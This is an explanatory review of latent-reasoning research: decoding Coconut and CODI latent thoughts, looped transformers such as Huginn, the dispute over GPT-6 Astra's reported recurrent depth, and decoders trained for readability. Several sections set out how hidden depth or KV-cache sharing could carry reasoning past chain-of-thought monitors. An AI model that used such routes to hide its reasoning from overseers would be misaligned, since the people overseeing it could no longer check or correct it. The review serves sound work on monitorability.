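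The latent thoughts do little on ProsQA, yet Coconut scores 98% and a model that answers directly scores 76%. The likely reason is that Coconut saw written solutions in training and the direct model didn't. Cywinski and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the usual comparison and trained a single network that can answer directly, after a written chain of thought, or after latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later did the same with both Coconut and CODI. Their GPT-2 network trained with Coconut scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without latent thoughts.

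On arithmetic, the same comparison gave results ranging from a 5.9-point gain for latent thoughts to a 2.4-point loss. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the loss with the Llama version of CODI, where Cywinski and colleagues had found a 4.9-point gain. The benefit of latent thoughts evidently depends on details of training, even with the same method and base model.

The logic puzzles may also be easier than they look. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every PrOntoQA problem can be solved by taking, at each fork, the branch with the most branches of its own. The prompt also mentions that branch most often, so a model could find it by counting words. They found that the models did not use the latent thoughts on either logic dataset, so they looked for reasoning steps only in arithmetic.

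### Working backwards from the answer

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read each latent thought by projecting it onto the vocabulary and keeping the ten highest-scoring tokens. The readings below are from the GPT-2 version of Coconut on Carmen's puzzles. They are numbered from 0, which is the vector the model computes at the opening marker.

| Latent thought | Relevant tokens among the top ten | Place in the solution |
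|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 10 | Numbers needed for 10 × 3 |
| 1 | 30 | Result of 10 × 3 |
| 2 | none (the list has "whereas" and "plus") | None |
| 3 | 5, 8 | Numbers needed for 5 × 8 |
| 4 | 40 | Result of 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 30 | First result again, just before the sum |
| 6 | 70 | Result of 30 + 40 |

A person can see the solution in this table, but people are good at seeing patterns in lists of numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced the human eye with a backtracking search, which starts from a known correct solution and works from its end:

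1. Check that the answer, 70, is among the top ten tokens where the model answers.
2. Look for the numbers that produce it, 30 and 40, in the latent thoughts.
3. For 40, look for 5 and 8 in a latent thought before it. For 30, look for 10 and 3 in the same way.
4. Count the solution as found only if every number turns up in an order that makes the calculation possible.

The search ignores plus and times signs because the models rarely encode them in a form that projection can detect. The researcher therefore has to supply the operation, for example by interpreting "10, 3, 30" as multiplication.

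For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found the dataset's own solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they let numbers in the question count as operands without appearing in a latent thought. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under this last rule, but only 8% to 17% without it. They seem to store intermediate results and take the original numbers from the question when needed.

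A loose enough search would find a solution anywhere. To check for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the same latent thoughts for any of five solutions of the same length from other problems, and found one only 2% to 8% of the time. This shows that ten tokens per vector can't match just any solution, but the test is fairly easy to pass because solutions to other problems mostly involve other numbers. Wrong solutions built from the numbers in the same question would be harder to tell apart from the right one.

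The readings can also show where a calculation went wrong. In one problem, Bailey receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks, ends up with 100 dollars, and must have started with 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140. Its latent thoughts contained 40 and then 140 as the top reading, with 60 lower on the list. It had apparently done the first step correctly and then added instead of subtracting. The search found a correct solution for 24% to 36% of all wrong answers, usually alongside a wrong solution that scored higher.

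Carmen's example also shows that a number can be readable in a vector that is never fed back into the model. Latent thought 6 decodes to "70", but the marker that ends latent mode replaces it as the next input. Later positions can still use attention to draw on the computation that produced it, but projection can't show whether they do.

### Proposing steps and testing them

Backtracking searches for a known correct solution, which a monitor watching a model at work wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second method, forward chaining, that starts from the latent thoughts. It takes the highest-scoring whole number in each thought as the result of a step and lists every sum, difference, product or quotient that could produce it from the numbers available at that point. Then it changes numbers in the prompt to see which candidate calculation still matches the result.

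In one example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. In the Llama version of CODI, latent thought 2 decodes to 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the prompt | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | If the step is 22 − 5 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

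Only 22 − 5 fits every row. The same procedure gives 22 + 17 = 39 at latent thought 4 and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, forward chaining recovered a complete solution for 93% of correctly answered problems if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a monitor without access to the right answer could use an incomplete solution as a hint that the model's answer is wrong.

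Forward chaining gives better evidence than a plain reading does that the latent thought contains the result of a particular calculation, because it changes the prompt. It doesn't test whether the model uses that result, since changing "5" to "6" in the question also changes everything else the model might be relying on. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the steps they recover cause the answer.

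Cywinski and colleagues had tested that link directly in a research sprint on the Llama version of CODI. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with small numbers. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then everyone recruits 2 people, so the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Projection showed 8 in the third latent thought and 16 in the fifth (numbers 2 and 4 counting from 0, as in the medal problem).

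The researchers then overwrote those latent thoughts with averages taken from other prompts. Accuracy stayed the same when the other prompts had the same intermediate value, even though they described different situations, but fell when the values differed. Overwriting the fifth latent thought with one that represented another value made the model give the answer that follows from that value much more often than overwriting it with a random vector did. The rate wasn't very high, but the model could still partly work out the original answer from the numbers in the question.

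To block that route, Cywinski and colleagues obscured the numbers in the question by averaging activations over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the latent thoughts back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with a baseline of 55%. Latent thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, which suggests that the model mostly used them for those values. This is the best available evidence that the model uses the decoded steps in arithmetic with a fixed structure.

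### Several paths at once?

Hao and colleagues argued that on ProsQA, the model could keep several possible next steps in one latent thought and narrow them down later, much as a breadth-first search explores every branch at one level before going deeper. A written chain of thought has to name one next step. Zhu and colleagues later showed in theory how this could work, with each latent thought holding an average of all the places reachable so far.

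Hao and colleagues looked for such a search by stopping the model after one or two latent thoughts, making it continue in words, and recording the probability of each possible next concept. In one problem, the chain started from "Alex", who belonged to four categories. After one latent thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch, beyond "grimpus". If the model had been following only the "lempus" branch, it shouldn't have reached "rorpus". Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several candidates after the first latent thought and more concentrated after the second.

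Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't dispute that these probabilities look like a search. But they object that Coconut's training includes many examples that switch from latent thoughts to written steps, so it is unsurprising that the model can produce a next step when made to. They expect that if Hao and colleagues had asked for the final answer instead, the model would have given it without any latent thoughts. The model may still do some search as it reads the question, but that search wouldn't happen in the latent thoughts.

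Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached a similar view by tracking which words the latent thoughts pointed to. Suppose every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, and the model must say whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. "Wug" is the correct next step, "zug" is a wrong neighbour and "blicket" is the target. A parallel search should at first show "wug" and "zug" together, but in a fine-tuned Coconut model the target dominated from the start. The model had apparently found the answer in one pass and copied it from one latent thought to the next. Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one point in each of the four models the researchers fine-tuned, which had up to 1.7 billion parameters.

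They got a different result from small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA. The correct next step scored highest in these models' latent thoughts, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share of the probability. Removing the latent thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Part of that drop may come from training, which taught the models to name the first place on the path after one latent thought, the second after two, and so on. A model with no latent thoughts may therefore name the wrong place. Even so, the readings from these models match the theory far better than those from fine-tuned models.

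Pretraining on ordinary text may discourage parallel search, since it rewards a model for settling on one next word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Pythia-1B, an open language model, equal mixtures of several words and looked at the output of its last layer. Early in pretraining the model spread its predictions widely, but it increasingly concentrated them on a single token as pretraining went on. Training on text can't be the whole explanation, though, because small models that learned to write out their reasoning before switching to latent thoughts still showed signs of parallel search.

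The same team tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and feeds the model a mixture of word vectors weighted by the model's own probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, most mixtures were close to a single word. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly what results when one word has 95% of the weight and another has 5%. Replacing a mixture with its top word made almost no difference inside the model. When mixtures contained real alternatives, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions, which have little to do with exploring different solutions.

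Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement on a control model that could not carry a search from one latent thought to the next through the loop. This "pause-as-thought" model has fixed, learned vectors in the latent-thought positions but goes through the same training stages as Coconut. It showed the same supposed sign of search. When the researchers kept the loop but mixed up the training stages, the pattern reversed, so it seems to come from the order of training rather than from the loop.

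Hao and colleagues' own results had already suggested this. Their pause-as-thought model scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. On GSM8k, where latent thoughts matter more, it scored 24.1%, compared with 34.1% for Coconut.

### Faithful steps or shared patterns

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that latent thoughts in general are compressed but faithful versions of written steps. Aswal and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that latent thoughts are hidden computation and should not be treated as hidden explanations.

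Chang and colleagues worked with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, larger than those in most other studies. They compared latent thoughts with the hidden states of a model writing out the same solution and found that the two sets of vectors were arranged similarly. They also trained a linear map to turn one into the other. The mapped vectors matched the written steps much better than unmapped ones did, but this is weak evidence because the map was trained to produce the match. Training the map on randomly paired problems, as Hewitt and Liang did with random labels for probes, would show how much of the result comes from the map.

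They then intervened on whole latent thoughts. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of the answers. Turning one early latent thought towards a vector from a similar solved problem changed 21.5%, and nudging it in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. Transplanting a complete sequence of latent thoughts from one problem to another changed only 2.5%, whereas transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that the transplanted latent thoughts shifted the model towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time. That is hard to call the transfer of a plan without knowing how often an unrelated transplant would do the same.

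These experiments show that latent thoughts can influence answers, and small edits of this kind raised accuracy on maths problems by 0.4 to 1.8 points. They give much less support for the word "faithful", because almost nine in ten answers stayed the same when every latent thought was removed, and none of the edits changed a decoded step to see whether the answer changed to match.

Aswal and colleagues mostly used GPT-2, and intervened in three ways. The simplest was to remove all the latent thoughts.

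| Model | Logic, with latent thoughts | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with latent thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On arithmetic, projection found correct intermediate results more often overall in the pause-as-thought model than in CODI. Yet the pause-as-thought model lost only 5 points without the decoded positions, while CODI lost 16. How much a decoder can read from a model is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that content. The Coconut model with mixed-up stages even did better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts.

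For their second intervention, they ran the model on a problem with a different answer and restored the original activations at chosen positions. The effect of each restoration was

effect = 1 − (distance from the original output after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On logic problems, restoring the latent thoughts recovered nothing. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent thoughts together brought Coconut and CODI closer to the original answer than restoring the question did.

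Finally, Aswal and colleagues looked for the few directions in each latent thought that most affected the model's error, and weakened or amplified only those. On arithmetic, erasing them lowered accuracy, while erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. On logic problems, erasing them had no effect, but greatly amplifying them changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. They argue from this that latent thoughts influence answers to varying degrees, rather than being either used or ignored. But amplifying directions by a factor of up to 100 takes a model far from its normal operation, as they partly concede. The amplification results show that a latent thought could affect an answer, but leave open the more interesting question of whether it normally does.

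The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that latent thoughts can affect answers, and the pause-as-thought result doesn't show that the decoded numbers are wrong, because a model with fixed vectors can also store a real intermediate result at those positions. But the result undermines the inference that a step we can read shows how latent reasoning works. To show that, researchers need to change the decoded value itself and see the answer change accordingly, as Cywinski and colleagues did.

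Model size may explain part of the remaining difference. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced Coconut's latent thoughts with averages, the GPT-2 version lost 26 points on arithmetic and the larger Llama version lost only 5.8. Stronger models may do more of the arithmetic while reading the question, which would fit the small effect Chang and colleagues saw in theirs. But CODI lost at least 25 points at both sizes, so the pattern is far from established.

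### Small models taught from written solutions

All of these decoding results come from models trained on written solutions, which may be why projection works on them. Coconut begins training by writing out every step, and CODI keeps writing out the steps during training to act as its own teacher. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on models with less grounding in natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Cywinski and colleagues raise the same concern about models trained purely by reinforcement learning, without a teacher that writes out the steps.

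Backtracking fails more often on longer problems. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found a correct solution in 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones, and for CODI the rate fell from 85% to 20%. Some of these failures come from the method itself. In a problem about crabs, Coconut added 36, 46 and 40 in one step, while the known solution used two, so the search failed even though the model's route was valid. In another problem, the model seemed to store 30% as 30, while the search looked for 30/100.

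Because projection yields only single tokens, forward chaining works only if every number in a problem is one token and different from the others. Of the 1,319 test problems, 460 met this requirement. The possible operations must also be few, and each step must have a definite result. Arithmetic meets these two conditions, but weighing a patient's symptoms or deciding whether to cheat on a test does not. Some later designs avoid fixed word lists by training a decoder together with the reasoning model.

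A larger base model can make the latent thoughts harder to read. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe switched Coconut's base model from GPT-2 to Llama, the share of problems with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points, even though the larger model answered slightly more questions correctly. For CODI, the same switch changed the share by no more than 8 percentage points.

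## Models that loop their layers, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Coconut and CODI carry a vector from one position in the text to the next. Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, instead run the same group of layers several times at a single position before producing a word. They can therefore take more steps between two words without adding latent thoughts to the sequence. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes this as a "vertical" chain of thought.

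### How loops add depth

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates the effect with a four-layer model. If layers 2 and 3 run three times, the vector passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model performs eight sequential steps with four layers.

Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, works on the same principle. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided its eight layers into three groups. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, *e*. Four core layers form the loop, *R*. Two closing layers, the coda, turn the result into scores for the next word. The loop updates a state, *s*:

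*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ)

The state starts as random noise, and every pass receives the latest state and the same *e*. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess through repeated small corrections and needs the data for each correction. If the model received *e* only at the start, the result would depend only on the starting point. The random start encourages the model to settle on the same result wherever it begins.

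With *r* loops, the number of layers the vector passes through is

depth = 2 + 4*r* + 2

Huginn can take 8 steps in sequence before each token with one loop, 132 with 32 loops and 260 with 64. An ordinary eight-layer model would have to generate 17 tokens to take at least 132 steps in sequence. These counts are upper limits, because some passes may not be useful.

Huginn trained mostly on web text, scientific writing, code and mathematics, with the number of loops varying randomly around an average of 32. Unlike Coconut, it was not trained to replace written steps with vectors, so nothing in its training ties a particular loop to a particular step. Looping also does not guarantee extra reasoning. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were as good with 1 loop as with 32.

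In the successful run, extra loops greatly improved Huginn's score on GSM8k, the arithmetic dataset from the Coconut experiments. It scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32, writing out its reasoning both times. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, eight loops gave nearly the full benefit.

Geiping and colleagues also plotted how far each token's state was from its final value after each pass, with a row for each token and a column for each pass. Some tokens' states settled much faster than others, and those for the key part of a question settled slowly. On prompts that required work with numbers, some states circled instead of moving straight to a fixed point. Such a plot shows where the state is still changing, but not what the model is computing there.

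### Reading Huginn loop by loop

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for that content with two decoders, vocabulary projection and the coda lens. The coda lens sends a state through Huginn's two closing layers before projecting it onto the vocabulary, as the model does after its last loop. The researchers gave Huginn arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to return only the answer, and ran 16 loops.

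The two decoders gave very different readings of the same states. These are the top five tokens from two of the four looped layers, which Lu and colleagues label R1 to R4:

| State | Vocabulary projection | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same pattern appeared in every loop. Across 100 questions, projection gave many numbers after R1, R2 and R3 but almost none after R4. The coda lens gave almost only numbers after R4 and almost none after R1 and R2. A researcher who used only projection on the states after R4 would have concluded that they contained nothing about arithmetic.

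Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output must suit both R1, which starts the next loop, and the coda, which follows if the loop ends there. Huginn's design also makes it easy for R4 to use a different code. An ordinary transformer would only add to the residual stream, but Huginn uses a learned matrix to combine R4's output with *e* before the next loop begins, so R4's code can differ as long as the matrix can convert it. A simpler explanation for the coda lens results is that the coda receives only R4's output during training, so states from R1 are unfamiliar input.

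Lu and colleagues looked for reasoning steps by choosing the most readable layer for each decoder and tracking how highly the decoder ranked the intermediate result and the answer from loop to loop. In 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in two stages, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two changed places at around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues think this could mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer using the intermediate result, but they didn't test this.

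This is weak evidence against hidden steps. Each loop has four layers, and such a short sum may need only one or two loops, so a reading taken once per loop could show both numbers appearing together. Lu and colleagues used the word "the" as a baseline, but a model predicting a number may rank every digit above "the", so an unrelated digit would have been a better control. Huginn also answered only 19% of the full set of 2,000 questions correctly, so there may have been little reasoning to find. Lu and colleagues accept that their tools could have missed subtler steps and suggest activation patching as a next test.

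In their accuracy tests, Huginn without written reasoning solved 3.1% of GSM8k problems with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32, with no further gain at 256. With written reasoning, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring. The loops helped Huginn use written reasoning but couldn't replace it.

### Looped models in 2026

Some newer models use far fewer loops. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. Its developers found that more passes improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

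Looping saves memory because each pass reuses the same weights. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop is a full pass through the shared layers, so the time needed for each word rises with the number of loops. The key-value (KV) cache, which stores what later tokens need for attention, normally grows in proportion as well. Writing out reasoning also takes memory, though. In a 24-layer model that *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* examines, the cache for 64 thinking tokens was 2.1 to 3.3 times the size of the paper's entire looped core.

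Raschka also reviews SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. SMELT estimates that running the middle half of the layers twice reduces the training computation needed for a given quality by about 7% to 18%. A developer could adopt loops for that reason alone, without wanting to hide reasoning. But in an earlier experiment that Raschka describes, loops barely changed how much a model could memorise, while improving its multi-step mathematics. Loops therefore seem to help with the kind of work that a chain of thought would otherwise record.

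### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth. The claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with an expletive.

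Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, as saying that he didn't know whether Astra's chain of thought was much less monitorable than those of earlier models. He feared that OpenAI could go on to increase the recurrence massively and destroy monitorability. Infobae notes, however, that The Information described a limited use of loops and expected the chain of thought to stay readable.

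Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim observes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and that OpenAI answered a request for more detail by pointing to the same post. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that three other researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll, soon made similar statements.

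OpenAI has publicly stated a depth figure, but the claim that Astra loops its layers rests on The Information's report. Raschka thinks loops are highly likely, but notes that the figure would also fit an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* presented the loops as fact, although the Pachocki statement it quotes doesn't confirm them.

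The same article also reports that, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, including Korbak and Balesni, who had both worked on Korbak and colleagues' 2025 case for preserving readable reasoning. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account. They linked their dismissal to their warnings about the loss of monitorability, and denied having tipped off The Information. Their joint letter urged companies that rely on monitorability not to go ahead with developments that would reduce it further.

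In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does a base model that predicts text better. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give models more control over what they write. Inc. Russia reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to Astra. The phrase "some architectural changes" doesn't confirm that Astra has loops, but it complicates the position Pachocki took in September, when he blamed the decline in monitorability on causes that didn't depend on architecture. The November study, which he co-authored, lists architecture as an influence on one of its two measures, though it acknowledges that both are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

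### What a factor of two establishes

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for illustration. On that assumption, Pachocki's figure would limit Astra to 240 layers' worth of steps before each token. The limit is the same whether those steps come from 240 separate layers or from 120 layers run twice, so in this respect a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary model of equal depth. If a scheme needed 1,000 layers' worth of sequential steps, Astra would have to write at least four tokens along the way.

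That rules out a model that works through a long plan without writing anything. But it doesn't guarantee that a reader would learn much, because four tokens may be only a short phrase.

Researchers disagree about how low a limit on sequential operations has to be to offer real protection. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a definition by Fabien Roger under which a model still relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 operations in sequence bypass readable words. Roger puts one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so even 250 such passes before each token would meet his definition. Geoffrey Irving considers this far too generous and calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He asked experts in circuit complexity, the study of what computations of limited size or depth can do, who agreed that a depth limit has to be very low to achieve much.

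The same essay cites an estimate that supports Irving's concern. Across a set of open models, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the time horizon without a chain of thought, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6

Doubling a model's depth could therefore make the tasks it can finish without writing out its reasoning six times as long. The estimate is rough, since the models differed in other ways, and repeating existing layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

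Direct tests suggest that Astra is well ahead of the earlier trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the AI Security Institute's result for mathematics. The same project's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, which makes the estimate less reliable. The results also don't show that loops caused Astra's lead. Raschka attributes most of its improvement to better training methods and data.

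Greenblatt's main objection concerns future models. He argues that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for depth that OpenAI currently keeps low. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after slight retraining, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in the next model. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed before training, but Huginn's can be changed afterwards, and Geiping and colleagues ran it with 128 loops to map its states. Greater depth threatens monitoring only if it improves the model's performance. Lu and colleagues saw no gain from running Huginn beyond 32 loops without written reasoning, and Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes. Both models are much smaller than Astra, so we can't tell from these results what would happen at its scale.

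### Hidden depth across several tokens

Pachocki also did not specify in his short statement whether he counted depth per token or over a whole answer. For an ordinary transformer, the count per token is enough, because the result of a late layer can get back to an early one only through written tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that a looped model can also carry such results back through its cache.

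If every loop has its own place in the cache, the first loop of a new token can read only what earlier tokens stored in their first loops. Huginn can also run with a smaller cache, in which later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. With ten loops and room for five, loop 6 overwrites the entry from loop 1. The next token's first loop then reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop, and five loops later the model stores an updated result for the token after that. Each token adds about five loops to the chain, so 100 tokens could carry a chain of about 500 loops. The information would pass through the cache, so the words could be filler.

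Geiping and colleagues had already noted that this kind of cache sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests. They found that the sharing didn't reduce Huginn's score on a conversation benchmark. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between passes, got a worse model and released a version with separate caches. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works, so any claim that Astra shares it this way is speculation.

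The post tests the idea by giving models long lists of small calculations, such as *b* = *b* − *d*, and asking for one final value without any written reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra managed about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. Some of that lead came from statistical shortcuts that let Astra predict the result without doing every step. All the models did worse on new versions designed to block the shortcuts, but Astra still led the others by roughly a factor of three. The post acknowledges that this doesn't prove Astra shares its cache. But if Pachocki's figure is right, a model no more than twice as deep as another can complete calculations more than twice as long without writing them down.

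## Latent reasoners trained together with a decoder

Vocabulary projection works on Coconut and CODI only when the model happens to store a step in a form its output matrix can decode. Developers can instead train for readability by adding a second network, called an auxiliary decoder. While the model learns to reason in vectors, the decoder learns to turn each vector back into the written step it replaced.

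Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) adopted this design in *SIM-CoT* mainly to stop training from collapsing. When they gave Coconut more latent thoughts, accuracy generally rose up to four, but with five it could fall to 12.5%. In a failed model the latent thoughts were almost identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a healthy model with the same number of latent thoughts. They also decoded almost entirely to numbers, with hardly any plus or minus signs. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training signal, which rewards the right answer without indicating which latent thought should hold which step.

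### An answer loss and a step loss

In Carmen's puzzle problem, the first latent thought, *z*₁, should stand for "10 × 3 = 30". SIM-CoT's decoder receives *z*₁, but not the question, and must write that step one token at a time. Training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ × answer loss + λ₂ × step loss

step loss = −Σₖ Σₜ log *p*(token *t* of step *k* | *z*ₖ, earlier tokens of step *k*)

The penalty is 0.11 if the decoder gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. Corrections based on this penalty pass back through the decoder into the latent thought and the model that produced it, so the model learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can write the step. The answer loss trains the model to reach the right answer from the question and its latent thoughts.

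The model does not take the decoder's output as input, so developers can remove the decoder after training without changing the model's answers. The model then runs as fast as any other with the same number of latent thoughts. To inspect a run, developers reattach the decoder and feed it the saved vectors. For a problem about a watermelon harvest, Wei and colleagues obtained four steps this way: 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21.

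Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, trained their looped model, LOTUS, with and without a step loss. This loss trains the latent positions to give the tokens of the written solution through the model's own output matrix, so LOTUS needs no separate decoder. With both the step loss and the answer loss, the 3-billion-parameter version solved 70.0% of GSM8k problems, and the top-scoring token matched the written solution 70.9% of the time. With the answer loss alone, the match fell to 9.4%, but the model still solved 63.3% of the problems, so a model can evidently reason fairly well in vectors that this method can't read.

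Training with the step loss alone gave a match of only 9.1%, which is surprising because that loss trains exactly what the test measures. Fan and colleagues suggest that the answer loss makes the separate positions fit together.

### Variations on the design

*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that take images. The system, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, takes a picture and a question and produces three latent thoughts before answering. The latent thoughts stand for written reasoning, which the researchers split into three parts for training. A decoder with 0.6 billion parameters learns to write the next part of this reasoning from the current latent thought. Its text therefore shows where the reasoning is heading, which may differ from what the model has already worked out.

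CoLT adds two losses. One trains a small network to predict each latent thought from the one before. The other, called backward decoding, compares the decoder's internal state after reading a written step with the corresponding latent thought. Used alone, backward decoding raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 63.6% to 69.3%, more than the step loss did. The published formula can't explain this gain, because it blocks gradients from reaching the latent thoughts and so trains only the decoder, which plays no part in answering. Either the code differs from the formula or the gain has another source.

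Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) replaces free-form vectors with a fixed set of codes. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, build it in four steps. (Chang also led the earlier study that called latent thoughts compressed but faithful.)

1. Render a written solution as an image of text.
2. Compress the image into a few vectors with the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images.
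3. Replace each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 10,000 vectors, and train a decoder to recover the original text from these entries.
4. Add the 10,000 codes to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to write a sequence of codes, then the answer.

The language model can now learn its latent reasoning by ordinary next-token prediction. The decoder keeps training alongside it, but the decoder's errors no longer affect the language model. Any readability therefore comes from the codebook, whose entries the decoder had already learned to translate.

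A final stage of reinforcement learning uses the decoder again. The model gets a reward for the right answer, and a smaller one if a frozen language model reaches the right answer from the question and the decoded text. The second reward raised accuracy on GSM8k from 59.6% to 63.3%. But this reward is a weak check on the decoding, because the frozen model may solve the problem from the question alone.

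### Accuracy and speed

Each row compares latent reasoning with written reasoning on the same base model.

| System | Base model and test | Latent | Written | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT with Coconut | GPT-2, GSM8k | 44.8% | 42.7% | 2.3 times fewer tokens |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8k | 64.1% | 71.7% | 3.8 times fewer tokens |
| CoLT | Qwen3-VL-8B, average of eight image benchmarks | 79.1% | 75.7% | 10.1 times faster |
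| DLR | Qwen3-VL-4B, GSM8k | 63.3% | 81.2% | 20 times fewer tokens |
| DLR | Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 (competition problems) | 54.0% | 69.4% | 11 times fewer tokens |

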